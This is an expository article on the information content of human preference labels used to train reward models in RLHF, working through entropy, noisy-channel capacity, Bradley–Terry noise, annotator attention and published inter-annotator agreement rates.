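# How Many Bits of Information a Human Preference Label Carries

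## What it means to count the bits in a preference label

A preference label records one human judgement of an AI model's output. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers of language models collect many of these labels and use them to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict how much people would like any given answer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

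A choice between two answers has only two possible outcomes, so a label can carry at most one bit. It is harder to determine how much of that bit concerns what people value, and stating that question precisely requires a few definitions.

### From a choice to a score

Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on the method, describes the usual procedure. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, and an annotator picks one. The developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state into a single number r, the answer's score. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). By this formula, the probability that a person prefers A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 95% if A scores three points higher.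 Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset, which is equivalent to maximizing the probability of the observed choices.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predicted choices, so no number of comparisons can determine the zero point of the scale.

The reason to count bits is that preference labels may carry too few of them to determine what people value. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the textbook, describes preference data as "sparse in count relative to the complexity it begins to represent". A reward function is a rule that assigns a score to every combination of prompt and answer. If what people value is complex (a claim with its own literature) and the feedback is thin, many different reward functions will fit all the labels equally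 well, and the choice between them will depend on something other than the feedback. There are at most 2ⁿ possible outcomes for n two-way labels, so a fixed training procedure, run on fixed pairs of answers with no other evidence about the people concerned, can produce at most 2ⁿ different reward models. If more than 2ⁿ sets of values are worth telling apart, some of them must share a reward model.

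### Twenty questions

Suppose a designer knows that the right reward function is one of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) equally likely candidates. Each candidate is a different combination of 20 two-way preferences: short answers or long ones, formal or casual, and so on. A perfect label comparing two answers that differ only in length settles the length preference and rules out half the candidates. A bit is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. The designer needs 20 bits to identify the right reward function, which 20 perfect, well-chosen labels can provide.

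Entropy, which Shannon introduced in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), extends this count to possibilities that are not equally likely. It is the average uncertainty in bits, H = Σ p log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. For N equally likely candidates, H equals log₂ N, which is 20 here. For a yes/no event with probability e, entropy is written h(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e)) and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at e = 0.5.

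Finding an unknown object by yes/no questions takes at least H questions on average, where H is the entropy of the distribution the object is drawn from. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) describes this result as basic to the field. The best strategy needs at most H + 1 questions on average, as Dagan, Filmus and colleagues note in *The entropy of lies* (2018).

The figure of 20 bits depends on what the designer knew at the start. If one favourite candidate has probability one half and the rest share the other half equally, the entropy drops to about 11 bits. The designer asks about the favourite first, and half the time needs no further questions. The other half of the time, the designer needs about 20 more. Prior knowledge therefore reduces the number of labels needed, and reward models start with a lot of it because developers build them from language models already trained on an enormous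 amount of human writing.

The figure also assumes good questions. A pair on which three quarters of the candidates favour the same answer yields 0.81 bits, and a pair on which they all agree yields nothing. Asking whether the target is one particular candidate out of the million yields about 0.00002 bits. These values are calculated assuming perfect answers. *Twenty (simple) questions* points out that the standard optimal strategy draws on an exponentially large stock of questions, some arbitrarily complex. An annotator can only compare the two answers shown, which are often whatever the language model happened to write.

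Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If R is the unknown reward function and L is a label, then I(L;R) = H(R) − H(R|L), where H(R|L) is the average entropy of R that remains once the label is known. In the example, the mutual information for the first perfect label is 20 − 19 = 1 bit. Mutual information is never negative, and it is symmetric, so L and R carry the same amount of information about each other.

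The number of bits a label carries is an average, and a single label can leave a designer less certain than before. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) shows this for information in general. Suppose a designer is 90% sure that people prefer the formal answer, and an annotator marks the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the label favours the casual answer, the designer should now think the two equally likely, so the uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1. The average gain over both possible labels is still positive and works out to 0.21 bits.

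The last of Shannon's terms, channel capacity, is needed because annotators make mistakes. *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem* (2016) models the game with an oracle whose answers are always right and a noisy channel that flips each answer with a fixed probability before the player sees it. For preference labels, the oracle is the preference that the label should record, and the channel is everything between that preference and the dataset, including haste, misreading and stray clicks. Channel capacity is the most information a channel can carry per use, over all ways of choosing what to send. It is 1 bit per label for a perfect annotator and 0.53 bits for one with a 10% error rate. A label carries the full 0.53 bits only if the two answers being compared were equally likely beforehand to be the better one. The designer who was already 90% sure therefore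 got only 0.21 bits from the same annotator.

If each label carries 0.53 bits, finding one candidate among 2²⁰ takes about 38 labels (20 / 0.53), instead of the 20 needed if each carried a full bit. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound on the number of questions needed when the candidates are in order and each question asks whether the target is above or below some point. The bound's main term is log n divided by the information per answer, and a second term grows as the allowed chance of choosing the wrong candidate shrinks. With 10% of answers wrong and a 1% allowed chance of choosing the wrong candidate, adding the two terms gives about 43 questions. This figure is only a rough guide, because the bound is exact only in the limit of many candidates.

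Deliberate lies require a different number of extra questions than random errors do. If up to k answers may be false, Dagan and colleagues show that the best strategy needs roughly H + kH₂ questions, where H₂ = Σ p log₂ log₂(1/p). For 2²⁰ equally likely candidates, H₂ works out to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 extra questions per lie. This matches the log₂ 20 bits needed to identify which of about 20 answers was false.

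The best questioners choose each question based on earlier answers. According to Lambert, vendors deliver preference data in weekly batches, so the companies that buy it can do this only coarsely.

### Three quantities that one label has

"The information in a label" can mean three things. One is the entropy of the label, H(L), which measures how unpredictable the label is. Another is the information about which answer is better, I(L;B), where B is the answer that the person's values favour when applied to the facts. The third is the information about the reward function, I(L;R). These quantities differ in the following cases. The values are calculated by assuming that each answer was equally likely beforehand to be the better one and that every candidate reward function scores correct answers above wrong ones.

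| Case | Entropy of the label | Information about which answer is better | Information about the reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator clicks at random | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Careful annotator; one answer to a chemistry question is right and the other wrong | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Careful annotator; the answers differ only in a disputed matter of taste | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same matter of taste, with 10% random errors | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |

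The chemistry label rules out none of the candidate reward functions, because they all rank correct answers higher. The label is still correct and useful to a developer, and a reward model may well get better at recognising sound chemistry by training on it. If the list had included a reward function that favours confident errors, the same label would have carried some information about R, because the third quantity always depends on which reward functions were in doubt.

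The data-processing inequality orders the last two quantities. If X affects Z only through Y, then X and Z share no more information than either shares with Y. Grünwald and Vitányi state that no processing of an outcome, deterministic or random, can increase the information it carries about something else. Here the reward function, together with the facts, determines which answer is better, and the annotator records the result with occasional errors. So I(L;R) ≤ I(L;B) ≤ H(L) ≤ 1 bit.

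This ordering holds only if the chance of a labeling error depends solely on which answer is better. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't meet this condition, because in it annotators contradict the scores more often when the scores are close. A label then also carries a little information about the size of the gap, so the middle variable in the chain has to be the score difference. In both cases, a label carries at most one bit.

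The inequality also applies to training. A reward model is built from labels and a pretrained language model, and no loss function or number of passes over the data can increase the information the labels carry about people's values. Anything more that the reward model captures must come from the pretrained model or another source. Simplifying the labels can lose information but cannot add any. Lambert mentions early work in which annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale and the developers reduced it to a two-way choice for training.

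### Program length

The measures above need a list of candidates with a probability for each, and nobody has such a list for human values. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't need one. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces x and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. For a reward function, the program would take a prompt and an answer as input and compute the score to some stated precision.

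Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as an extra input, not counting the bits in y. This is the more useful measure for reward models, because a program given a pretrained language model needs only enough bits to select and weigh concepts the model already represents, such as insults and apologies, rather than define them.

The bits that labels supply can't always be subtracted from the bits that values require, because the two counts may measure different quantities. Grünwald and Vitányi note that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however complex each message may be. If a designer knew that people's values followed one of two codes, each a thousand pages long, a single good label could be enough to identify which one, regardless of the codes' length.

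Their theorems also show when the comparison is sound. When objects come from a random source with a computable distribution, their average complexity is at least the entropy of the source and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the distribution plus a constant. If complexity is measured conditional on the distribution, its average equals the entropy up to a constant. The bits in the labels should therefore be compared with the complexity of the reward function conditional on everything the training procedure starts with, including the pretrained model and whatever it makes probable in advance. In the case of the two codes, the procedure starts with both texts, so the labels need to supply only about 1 bit.

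The agreement holds on average but can fail for a single object. Given the list of 2²⁰ candidates, a program can name any of them by its position in 20 bits plus a constant. Fewer than one in 1,024 can have a program shorter than 10 bits, because there are fewer than 2¹⁰ such programs, but the right reward function might be among them. The number of labels needed for an individual candidate does match its program length if the designer gives each candidate x a starting probability of about 2^(−K(x)), so that simpler candidates are more probable. If every label then halves the remaining probability, singling out x takes about K(x) perfect labels.

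The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that switching between two general-purpose languages changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This constant is essentially the length of a program that translates one language into the other. For this reason, they call a bare statement that an object has complexity b "not very meaningful". A 100-kilobyte translator, for example, would be 800,000 bits long. That hardly matters for a requirement in the billions of bits, but it could be far larger than a requirement of a few thousand bits.

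No program can compute K(x) exactly for every string x. People can find an upper bound by writing a program that outputs x or by running a compressor such as gzip, but they have no general way to tell whether a shorter description exists. The same limit applies to estimates of the complexity of human values. A short program that reproduced people's preferences would show that a small number of bits is enough, but a long search that failed to find one wouldn't prove that no such program exists.

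## One pairwise comparison as a noisy channel

A label from an annotator with a 10% error rate carries at most 0.53 bits. The formula for this limit depends only on the label error rate e.

Since mutual information is symmetric, the calculation can start from the label's side. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, do this to choose questions for robots that learn from human choices. They take the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer and subtract the person's own uncertainty when answering. Writing B for the better answer and L for the label,

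I(B;L) = H(L) − H(L|B).

Suppose the annotator marks the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is better. For a given B, the label is then a yes/no event with probability e, so H(L|B) = h(e). H(L) reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the two answers were equally likely beforehand to be the better one. The capacity is therefore

C = 1 − h(e).

The table below shows values calculated from this formula. The last column gives the capacity if the annotator flagged every guess.

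| Error rate e | h(e), bits | Capacity 1 − h(e), bits | Labels per bit | Capacity with guesses flagged, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 3.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 8.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 34 | 0.20 |

A low error rate removes a disproportionate amount of information because nobody knows which labels are wrong. If about 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a developer who knew which 100 could flip them and have 1,000 bits. Identifying the wrong ones takes about 469 bits (1,000 × h(0.1)), so the labels supply only the remaining 531. Even a rare error takes many bits to locate, since it could be anywhere in the dataset. An error rate of 1% loses 0.08 bits per label, eight times the loss from leaving 1% of the pairs unlabelled.

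At high error rates the trouble is dilution. An annotator who errs 40% of the time produces the same statistics as one who judges perfectly 20% of the time and tosses a coin for the rest. If this annotator flagged the coin tosses, the developer could discard them and keep 0.2 bits per label. Without flags, the capacity is 0.03. Let m = ½ − e be the annotator's distance from pure guessing. When m is small, the capacity is about 2.9m² bits, so halving m leaves a quarter of the information. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, proves limits of the same form. For m up to ¼, each label supplies on average between 2m² and 2.25m² nats of evidence that the annotator is doing something other than tossing a coin. (A nat is 1.44 bits.)

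Cutting the error rate from 40% to 30% quadruples the capacity but adds only 0.09 bits, while cutting it from 10% to 5% multiplies the capacity by 1.3 and adds 0.18 bits. Developers can use how often two annotators agree to estimate which row of the table fits their annotators.

The formula assumes that the developer knows e. If labels were always wrong and the developer knew this, each label would carry a full bit, because the developer could flip it to get the right answer.

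### When the error rate depends on the reward gap

The Bradley–Terry model has no single error rate. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out its assumptions about annotators in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every answer has a fixed true score for its prompt. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution for every prompt and pair. An annotator errs when the biases favor the lower-scoring answer by more than the gap between the true scores, so errors are less likely when the gap is larger.

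The reward gap is Δ = r(A) − r(B), and the annotator picks A with probability q = σ(Δ). The error rate is σ(−|Δ|). The table lists the error rate and two measures of information for several gaps, all calculated from the model.

| Size of gap | Error rate | Information about which answer is better, bits | Fisher information about the gap, q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
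| 1 | 27% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.72 | 0.05 |

The annotators' noise sets the unit of the gap. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as changing the noise level. A gap of 1 is the difference at which annotators pick the better answer 73% of the time.

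The third column supposes that the developer knows the size of the gap and doubts only its direction. Usually both are in doubt. The label's information about the gap is then

I(Δ;L) = h(E[σ(Δ)]) − E[h(σ(Δ))],

where E is the average over the gaps the developer considers possible. This is the subtraction of Bıyık and colleagues again: how unpredictable the label is to the developer, minus how unpredictable it would be to someone who knew the gap.

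When the gap Δ is small, σ(Δ) is about ½ + Δ/4, so the annotator's distance from guessing is m = Δ/4. The information, 2m², is then Δ²/8 nats. Averaged over possible gaps centred on zero, this is Var(Δ)/8 nats, or about 0.18 × Var(Δ) bits. Xing (2026) proves a more general version of this result in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*.

The approximation overestimates the information more as the gaps grow. If the gap is equally likely to be +1 or −1, it gives 0.18 bits, while the exact figure is 0.16. If the gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the exact figure is about 0.135. For gaps of +3 or −3, the approximation gives 1.6 bits, although a two-way label can carry at most 1 bit.

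### Finding the size of a gap and finding its sign

In the last two columns of the table, one value rises as the other falls. Fisher information measures how much a small change in an unknown quantity changes the probabilities of the observations. With n independent labels on one pair, the standard error of a good estimate of the gap is about 1/√(n·q(1 − q)). By this measure, labels are most informative on pairs that split annotators evenly, although a label on such a pair gives almost no information about which answer is better.

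Both statements are true because they concern different questions. Estimating a gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16 labels if the true gap is near 0 and about 89 if it is 3. A change in the gap is easier to detect near 0. Moving the gap from 0 to 0.5 raises the share of annotators who pick A from 50% to 62%, while moving it from 3 to 3.5 raises the share only from 95% to 97%.

Finding the sign of the gap means telling +Δ from −Δ, which are 2Δ apart. That distance is 0.2 for a gap of 0.1 and 6 for a gap of 3, where a single label gets the sign right 95% of the time. By Xing's formula for this test, a label supplies Δ·tanh(Δ/2) nats of evidence about the sign, which is 0.005 for a gap of 0.1 and 2.7 for a gap of 3. The near-even pair gives a more precise estimate of the gap, but the extra precision is far too small to offset the gap's closeness to zero.

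Under Lee's rule of thumb, it takes about 2.63/m² judgments to detect that a preference differs from 50–50, with a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of success. Lee derived the rule for comparing two language models across many prompts, but the arithmetic is the same for repeated judgments of one pair. A gap of 0.1 (m = 0.025) needs about 4,200 judgments, and a gap of 1 (m = 0.23) needs about 49.

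Noise also makes it possible to measure how much better one answer is than another. A perfectly consistent annotator who prefers A to B and B to C reveals the order of the three answers, but picks A over B every time whether A is slightly or vastly better. Similarly, Knox and colleagues prove that when the usual preference model is applied to sequences of actions without noise, even unlimited preferences may fail to identify a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one.

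How much the strength of a preference matters depends on how the reward model is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, since the developer uses it to pick good ones. But ordering new answers correctly usually depends on how strong people's preferences are. To rank an accurate but curt answer against a friendly one with a small mistake, the reward model has to reflect how much people value accuracy relative to friendliness, not just that they like both.

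Mistaking the sign of a small gap at least loses little reward, since choosing the worse of two answers that differ by 0.1 loses only 0.1. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove a related bound on the reward a system loses by choosing the answer its reward model scores highest. In general, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the reward model's squared error. If people's choices between the best answer and its rivals are rarely close to 50–50, the exponent rises from one third towards 1. With a squared error of 0.001, and ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from 0.1 towards 0.001.

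### Which even splits are worth labelling

An even split can arise because the developer is unsure or because the annotator is. Volume removal, a popular method for choosing questions, doesn't distinguish between these cases. It picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that its objective reaches its maximum when the robot shows two identical motions. A milder case is asking whether a robot arm should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which divides the candidates in half even though people can't see the difference.

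The information a label carries is the developer's uncertainty about the label minus the annotator's. If two answers are indistinguishable, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the label carries no information. If half the candidate reward functions strongly favour A and the other half strongly favour B, the developer's uncertainty is still 1 bit but the annotator's is close to 0, so the label carries nearly 1 bit.

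*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies Fisher information to reward models for language models. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features that the model computes from each answer. A comparison's information about the weights is q(1 − q) times a matrix built from the differences between the two answers' features. Two nearly identical answers have q near ½ but almost no difference in features, so comparing them provides almost no information. The most informative pairs differ widely in their features and only moderately in total reward. In tests with two datasets and three language models, methods that selected pairs on this principle performed best of the eight compared.

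### Differences that annotators don't notice

All of this relies on the assumption that the noise is the same for every pair, and Xing drops it. In Xing's model the probability of choosing A is

q = σ(η + βΔ).

Here Δ is the gap the annotator would report after taking in everything relevant. The nonnegative attention multiplier β scales the gap's effect on the label and can vary from pair to pair. The default η is a bias towards one answer for reasons unrelated to reward, such as appearing first on the screen. With β = 1 and η = 0, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

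The model's form comes from rational inattention, an economic theory. An annotator gains from choosing well, but each nat of information gathered about the two answers takes effort equivalent to a loss of κ in payoff. In the best trade-off, the log-odds of choosing A equal a default plus the difference in payoff divided by κ. So β is 1/κ, which is low when checking takes a lot of effort. Xing derives this only for a given state of the evidence and adopts the general formula as a simplified model, without claiming that the theory implies it.

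In one made-up pair, two good summaries differ slightly in style. The gap Δ is 0.2, and annotators see all of it (β = 1). In a second made-up pair, one summary contains an invented statistic that annotators have no time to check. The gap is 4, but β is 0.05. In both cases βΔ = 0.2, and 55% of annotators choose the better summary. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model to either set of labels would give a gap of 0.2. Xing calls the first case "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden", and argues that subtle misalignment is mostly of the hidden kind.

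This means an error on a near-even pair can lose a lot of reward after all. Choosing the worse summary in the second pair lowers the reward by 4 units, but the labels look exactly like those for a pair where it lowers the reward by 0.2.

When gaps are small, the information a label carries about reward is proportional to β². Attention multiplies all gaps by β and their variance by β², so the small-gap formula becomes β²Var(Δ)/8 nats. A label carries a quarter as much information at β = 0.5 as at full attention, a hundredth as much at β = 0.1, and none at β = 0. The Fisher information gains the same factor and becomes β²q(1 − q).

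A strong default lowers the information further. In the general small-attention formula, ½σ(η)(1 − σ(η))β²Var(Δ), a default that leads annotators to choose one answer 90% of the time cuts the information to 36% of its value with no default.

### Why labels cannot separate reward from attention

The labels on a pair depend only on the sum η + βΔ. Even with no default, a million labels on the invented-statistic pair would only give a more precise estimate of the product βΔ = 0.2. They could not distinguish a gap of 4 with β = 0.05 from a gap of 0.2 with β = 1. In Xing's analysis, the Fisher information matrix for Δ and β has a determinant of zero because the labels carry information about only one combination of the two quantities.

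The same ambiguity extends to whole datasets. For any rewards assigned to the answers and any attention assigned to the pairs, some set of defaults will reproduce the observed choice probabilities exactly. Even without defaults, any rewards that order each compared pair the way the majority did will fit if β for each pair is set to the observed log-odds divided by the assumed reward gap.

These results allow attention and the default to differ for every pair. If β were the same for every pair and there were no defaults, the fitted rewards would be the true ones times a constant, and their order would be right. Other researchers assume limits on this variation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) treats an annotator's reliability as a function of context and fits it together with the reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias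 in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reviews methods in which reliability varies with the type of feedback or the annotator's expertise. If Xing is right, such methods can separate reward from attention only through the restrictions they add, so their results depend on whether those restrictions hold.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking when every majority is correct. Xing's example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the log-odds in favour of the better answer are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C, and 0.5 for B over C, because the flaw that separates C from B is easy to spot when the two are side by side. Majorities of 52%, 52% and 62% then favour the right answer. No set of scores fits all three log-odds, because A's lead over C would have to be 0.6, the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are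 about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and zero for C, so B ranks first. Xing finds a small but statistically significant inconsistency of this sort in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, though pooling votes across prompts and annotators could also cause it.

### How many labels it takes to find the sign

Suppose a gap is either +δ or −δ, there is no default, and the developer knows β. Xing proves that if the chance of getting the sign wrong is to be at most p, the number of independent labels n must satisfy

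n ≥ 2(1 − 2p)² / (βδ·tanh(βδ/2)) ≥ 4(1 − 2p)² / (β²δ²).

For δ = 1 and p = 5%, the sharper form of the bound requires at least 4 labels with full attention (β = 1) and at least 325 with β = 0.1. A simple majority vote needs more than these minimums, which works out to 11 labels at β = 1 and about 1,080 at β = 0.1. By either measure, a tenfold loss of attention raises the number of labels needed close to a hundredfold.

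If β could be arbitrarily close to zero, no fixed number of labels would guarantee the correct sign. Choosing pairs more cleverly doesn't remove this limit unless it leads annotators to notice more. The same annotation budget may therefore be better spent on fewer comparisons with more time for each, if the extra time raises β.

### Response times as evidence about the gap

Labels alone can't separate a small gap from a hidden one, so Xing uses data from an earlier perception experiment by Tavares and colleagues. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants saw two rotated bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap in every trial, on a scale from −3 to 3. They also recorded response times and where people looked.

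Participants differed greatly in how strongly the gap affected their choices. The slope of the fitted choice curve, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For a gap of one step, a label carries about 0.04 bits from the least sensitive participant and 0.66 bits from the most sensitive, if each follows the fitted curve with no default. The slope reflects attention, effort and eyesight together, and the experiment can't separate them.

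Each label carried 0.33 bits about the sign of the gap, which is the capacity of a symmetric channel with an error rate of about 17.5%. It carried 0.0001 bits about the gap's size, largely because the design made left and right interchangeable, so the left bar was equally likely to be chosen overall whether the gap was large or small.

Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, about a tenth of what the label carried about its sign. A single label carried almost no information about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A website can record response time without any extra work from the annotator.

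Gaze behaved somewhat like the default η. At a given gap, an extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as for a one-step increase in the gap. People may also look longer at the bar they are about to choose, so longer gaze may not cause the choice.

Xing cautions that the task was perceptual, not preference annotation, and that response time depends on how difficult the choice is. The second caution is a serious one for language model answers. In the bars experiment, the hard trials were the ones with small gaps, so a slow response was a good sign of a small gap. An annotator comparing answers, however, might decide quickly after overlooking an invented statistic, or spend a long time checking if they suspect something. The experiment had no trials with a large gap that was hard to see, so it can't show whether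 response time would identify such pairs.

### Telling annotators what to look at

Instead of measuring a person's attention, a robot can direct it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature of a comparison its own attention multiplier. The robot identifies the features its earlier training covered poorly, shows a person two motions that differ in those features, and asks the person to concentrate on them. The model then sets β to zero for all other features.

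Twelve participants taught a simulated robot arm to carry a mug by answering ten questions on each of two tasks under each of four conditions. The researchers told them what to aim for, such as keeping the mug upright and away from a laptop, so the reward function the robot learned could be compared with a true one. Telling participants where to look significantly improved the learned reward function and made the questions easier to answer. The study is small, and because participants knew what to aim for, it doesn't show whether they would notice a flaw nobody had named.

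In simulations by the same researchers, when earlier training had neglected only one feature, instructions to focus on it helped for the first few questions, but then performance declined. The labels carried information about how people felt about that feature, but not about how to weigh it against the others. One participant in the user study was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

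## Annotator disagreement and labels that record no preference

The capacity formula includes the error rate e, which developers can't observe directly because they don't have the right answers. They can observe the agreement rate a, which is how often two annotators give the same label to the same pair. But they can calculate e from a only under certain assumptions about how annotators err.

### From agreement to bits

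Suppose two annotators err independently, each with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a = (1 − e)² + e².

Rearranging gives 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)², so e = (1 − √(2a − 1))/2. If the annotators agree on 73% of pairs, e is about 0.16 and the capacity, 1 − h(e), is 0.36 bits per label. At 63% agreement, e is about 0.25 and the capacity is 0.20 bits.

The equation has a second solution, because annotators who are wrong 84% of the time also agree on 73% of pairs. Agreement alone can't rule this out, so the conversion requires assuming that annotators are right more often than wrong.

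This estimate also assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is false if errors depend on the reward gap. If each pair instead has its own error rate e, and x = (1 − 2e)², two annotators agree on a pair with probability (1 + x)/2. The agreement rate a over the whole dataset therefore fixes the average of x at 2a − 1. As x rises from 0 to 1, the information in a label also rises from 0 to 1 bit, slowly at first and then faster. Spreading out the values of x around the same average therefore raises the average information. The average information is lowest when all pairs are equally hard and highest when every pair is either perfectly clear (x = 1) or a coin toss (x = 0).

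In the second case, 73% agreement means that out of 100 pairs, annotators judge 46 perfectly and guess on the other 54. They agree on all of the 46 and on half of the 54, which makes 73. The 46 clear labels carry 1 bit each and the rest carry none, so the average is 0.46 bits per label. For an agreement rate a, the average is 2a − 1 bits, which gives 0.26 at 63% agreement.

A developer gets these higher figures only if they know which pairs are hard. Otherwise, the 46 clear pairs and 54 coin tosses look like a single set of labels with a 27% error rate, and each label carries only 0.16 bits. At 63% agreement the corresponding figure is 0.05 bits. Uneven difficulty therefore raises the information per label if the developer can recognise hard pairs, but lowers it if they can't. Most developers are probably somewhere in between, because a reward model can learn from the text which kinds of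 pairs tend to be close.

Estimating the information pair by pair and then averaging is risky when each pair has only a few annotators. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, warns that entropy estimated from about three labels comes out too low. For example, three annotators who toss coins are unanimous a quarter of the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and split two to one otherwise, which gives 0.92 bits. The average estimate is 0.69 bits instead of the true 1, so worthless labels appear to carry 0.31 bits each. The overall agreement rate doesn't have this bias. Two coin tossers agree half the time on average, however few labels each pair has, so 2a − 1 is zero.

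### Measured agreement rates

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on labels from about 40 contractors. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group hired through the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. The paper also cites 73 ± 4% agreement among researchers in an earlier summarization project.

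OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, close to the rate at which labelers agreed with each other. How close this is to the highest possible accuracy depends on how difficulty varies between pairs. A model that always identified the better answer would match 84% of individual labels if all pairs were equally hard, but only 73% if every pair were either clear or a coin toss. The reward models could therefore be imperfect, or nearly perfect but trained on many coin tosses. Their accuracy was 69.6% for labelers outside the training data, so most of what they learned carried over to other people on the same team.

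*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure, about 63%, but this measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, on roughly 320 comparisons. The researchers suspected that this sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. But the dataset already left out comparisons in which the crowdworker had expressed only the weakest preference, which should have removed many close pairs.

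The figure of 0.20 bits assumes that researchers and crowdworkers err equally often. If their error rates differ, the formula becomes 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂), which has two unknowns. If the researchers made no errors, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37% and each of their labels would carry 0.05 bits. If the researchers erred 10% of the time, each crowdworker label would carry 0.08 bits.

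More recent agreement rates vary with the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time. *HREF* (2024) collected four labels per pair on how well language models followed instructions, from 16 annotators who had passed a qualification test. Agreement averaged 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 task categories. This is a leave-one-out rate, which compares each annotator with the others. If each annotator was compared with the majority vote of the other three, the rate overstates agreement between individuals, because a majority vote is wrong less often than a single annotator. A rate of 67% would then correspond to about 62% agreement between two annotators, and each label would carry 0.19 bits instead of 0.26.

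The table converts four of the rates into bits, assuming independent errors and, in the Anthropic row, equal error rates. "Uneven" means every pair is either perfectly clear or a coin toss.

| Who was compared | Agreement | Uneven, hard pairs unknown | All pairs equally hard | Uneven, hard pairs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT labelers, training group | 72.6% | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT labelers, held-out group | 77.3% | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
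| Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Judges of persuasiveness in *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56.0% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Many papers report a chance-corrected statistic, such as Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, instead of a percentage. These statistics are 0 when annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For a two-way choice in which each option wins half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa equals 2a − 1, which is shown in the right-hand column of the table. The persuasiveness data, with an alpha of 0.118, fit this formula well.

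Kappas for tasks with more than two labels don't convert so simply, but they also depend on the task. Three annotators comparing dementia-care dialogues, with ties allowed, reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026). In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators reached 0.71 with four possible labels and were unanimous on 70 of 100 items. That paper calls its task objectively decidable rather than a matter of taste. Agreement was much lower on ratings of how well AI assistants support human agency, a more value-laden question. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compared each of its crowdworkers with the average of the others and found a mean alpha of 0.320.

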